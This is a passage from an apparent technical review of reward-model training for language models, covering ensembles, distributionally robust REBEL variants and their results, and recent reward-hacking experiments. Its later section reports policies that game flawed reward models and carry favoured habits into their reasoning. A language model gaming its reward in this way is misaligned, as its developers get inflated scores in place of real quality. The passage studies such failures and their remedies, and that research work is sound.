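The ensemble worked because it included reward models with different length biases. When the training set favoured short summaries, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one that favoured long ones. Fisch and colleagues could include such a model because they knew that length was the problem and had built the subsets around it. A developer who doesn't know which feature is misleading can't choose subsets this way. When Fisch and colleagues instead made an ensemble from checkpoints of a single reward model's training run, it gave no gain. Those checkpoints had all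 learned from the same pairs and probably shared most of their errors, as heads on the same frozen backbone would.

Without an added bias, little of the advantage remained. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, where distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO, the ensemble policy won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO, lost 46.9% and tied the rest. Five extra reward models are a lot to train for a gain this small, unless the developer has reason to suspect a particular bias.

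### Robust regression on reward margins

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, keep one reward model and vary the data instead. Their method, DRO-REBEL, replaces the average squared error in each round of REBEL with the worst-case average over all distributions close to the training batch. The aim is a policy that still works when users' questions or preferences differ from those of the people who supplied the preference data.

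Three measures of closeness each give a different practical algorithm. With the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data points would have to move, the loss gains a penalty on how sharply the error changes when the data change slightly. With the KL divergence, each pair gets a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the pair's squared error and $\tau$ is a setting. The chi-squared version averages only errors above a threshold, which the algorithm recomputes at each step.

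The KL version gives more weight to pairs with larger errors. If four pairs have squared errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2, the last pair gets 67% of the weight at $\tau = 1$ instead of 25%. This is useful if the policy fits an unusual kind of prompt poorly. But if the error is large because the reward model gave that pair a wildly wrong score, training puts the most weight on matching the mistake. The theory in Sahu and Wells assumes that errors in the reward margins average to zero, which excludes systematic errors such as a bias toward longer responses.

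In one test, they trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset. For each prompt, they paired the responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest out of ten. They then tested the policies on Anthropic's human comparisons, which they had not used for training. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which training had raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The margins of error are 1 to 2 points.

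| Method | 1B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| DPO, KL-robust | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein-robust | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| REBEL, KL-robust | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL, chi-squared-robust | 77.3 | 78.0 |

On existing responses, the policy's implicit reward was 2 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate with the robust versions of REBEL than with the original. But nobody judged the responses that the policies wrote, and for DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between this kind of accuracy and the win rate.

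Two smaller tests did score new responses. In one, Sahu and Wells trained GPT-2 on a reward that weighted anger at 10% and fear at 90%, then changed the weights at test time. The scores of DPO and REBEL fell steadily as the weights moved away from those used in training, while the chi-squared version's scores stayed high. In the other, the robust versions did better on ArmoRM ratings not used in training. Both tests support robustness to a change in people's preferences when the reward model measures those preferences correctly.

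### Reward hacking in recent experiments

Preference reward models are still easy to exploit. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, ran reinforcement learning on clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Habits that the reward model favoured spread to most responses and to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score.

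In their remedy, a language model reads samples of the policy's responses during training and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. This allowed longer training and improved the benchmark results, even after they had retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. The method needs fresh responses, so developers who distil on fixed responses could penalise the bad habits already in their data, but not those that emerge during training.

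Errors in fixed data can also resurface later. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies number puzzles with two rewards, a flawed one for training and a true one for evaluation. It reports that fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, fewer than 200 (1.2%) of which exploited the flaw, strongly increased exploitation during later reinforcement learning. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly exploited the flaw even after this training.

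Staying close to the reference model during offline training may not help either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained policies with DPO, where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and then trained them online against a reward model. Reward hacking was worst at the largest $\beta$, with a damage score of 146, compared with 43 at the middle setting and 31 at the lowest. The paper argues that a large $\beta$ makes responses less varied and so pushes them away from the reward model's training data, but it also found that responses were slightly closer to those data at high $\beta$. With only three settings and no convincing mechanism, the result is a reason to test high-$\beta$ DPO followed by online training before relying on it.

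A language model can be a misleading teacher too. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sorted a student's responses into ten groups by how strongly the teacher favoured them. In one setting, the groups that the teacher favoured most were also the most often correct. In another, with Qwen3-4B as the student, the groups that the teacher favoured most were the least often correct, and training collapsed. Masking the pathological responses allowed training to recover, and starting from a cleaner student avoided the collapse.

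*IR$^3$* (2026) proposes similar filtering for reward models. It splits a learned reward into a part that reflects quality and a part that reflects exploitable features, then fine-tunes the policy on responses that score high on the first and low on the second. This avoids the computing time of PPO.

None of these experiments distils a preference reward model into a policy using its reward margins, so they don't show how often policies trained this way hack their rewards. Developers who distil on fixed responses can at least read the highest-scoring ones and remove the bad ones before the policy trains on them, as they can with RAFT.
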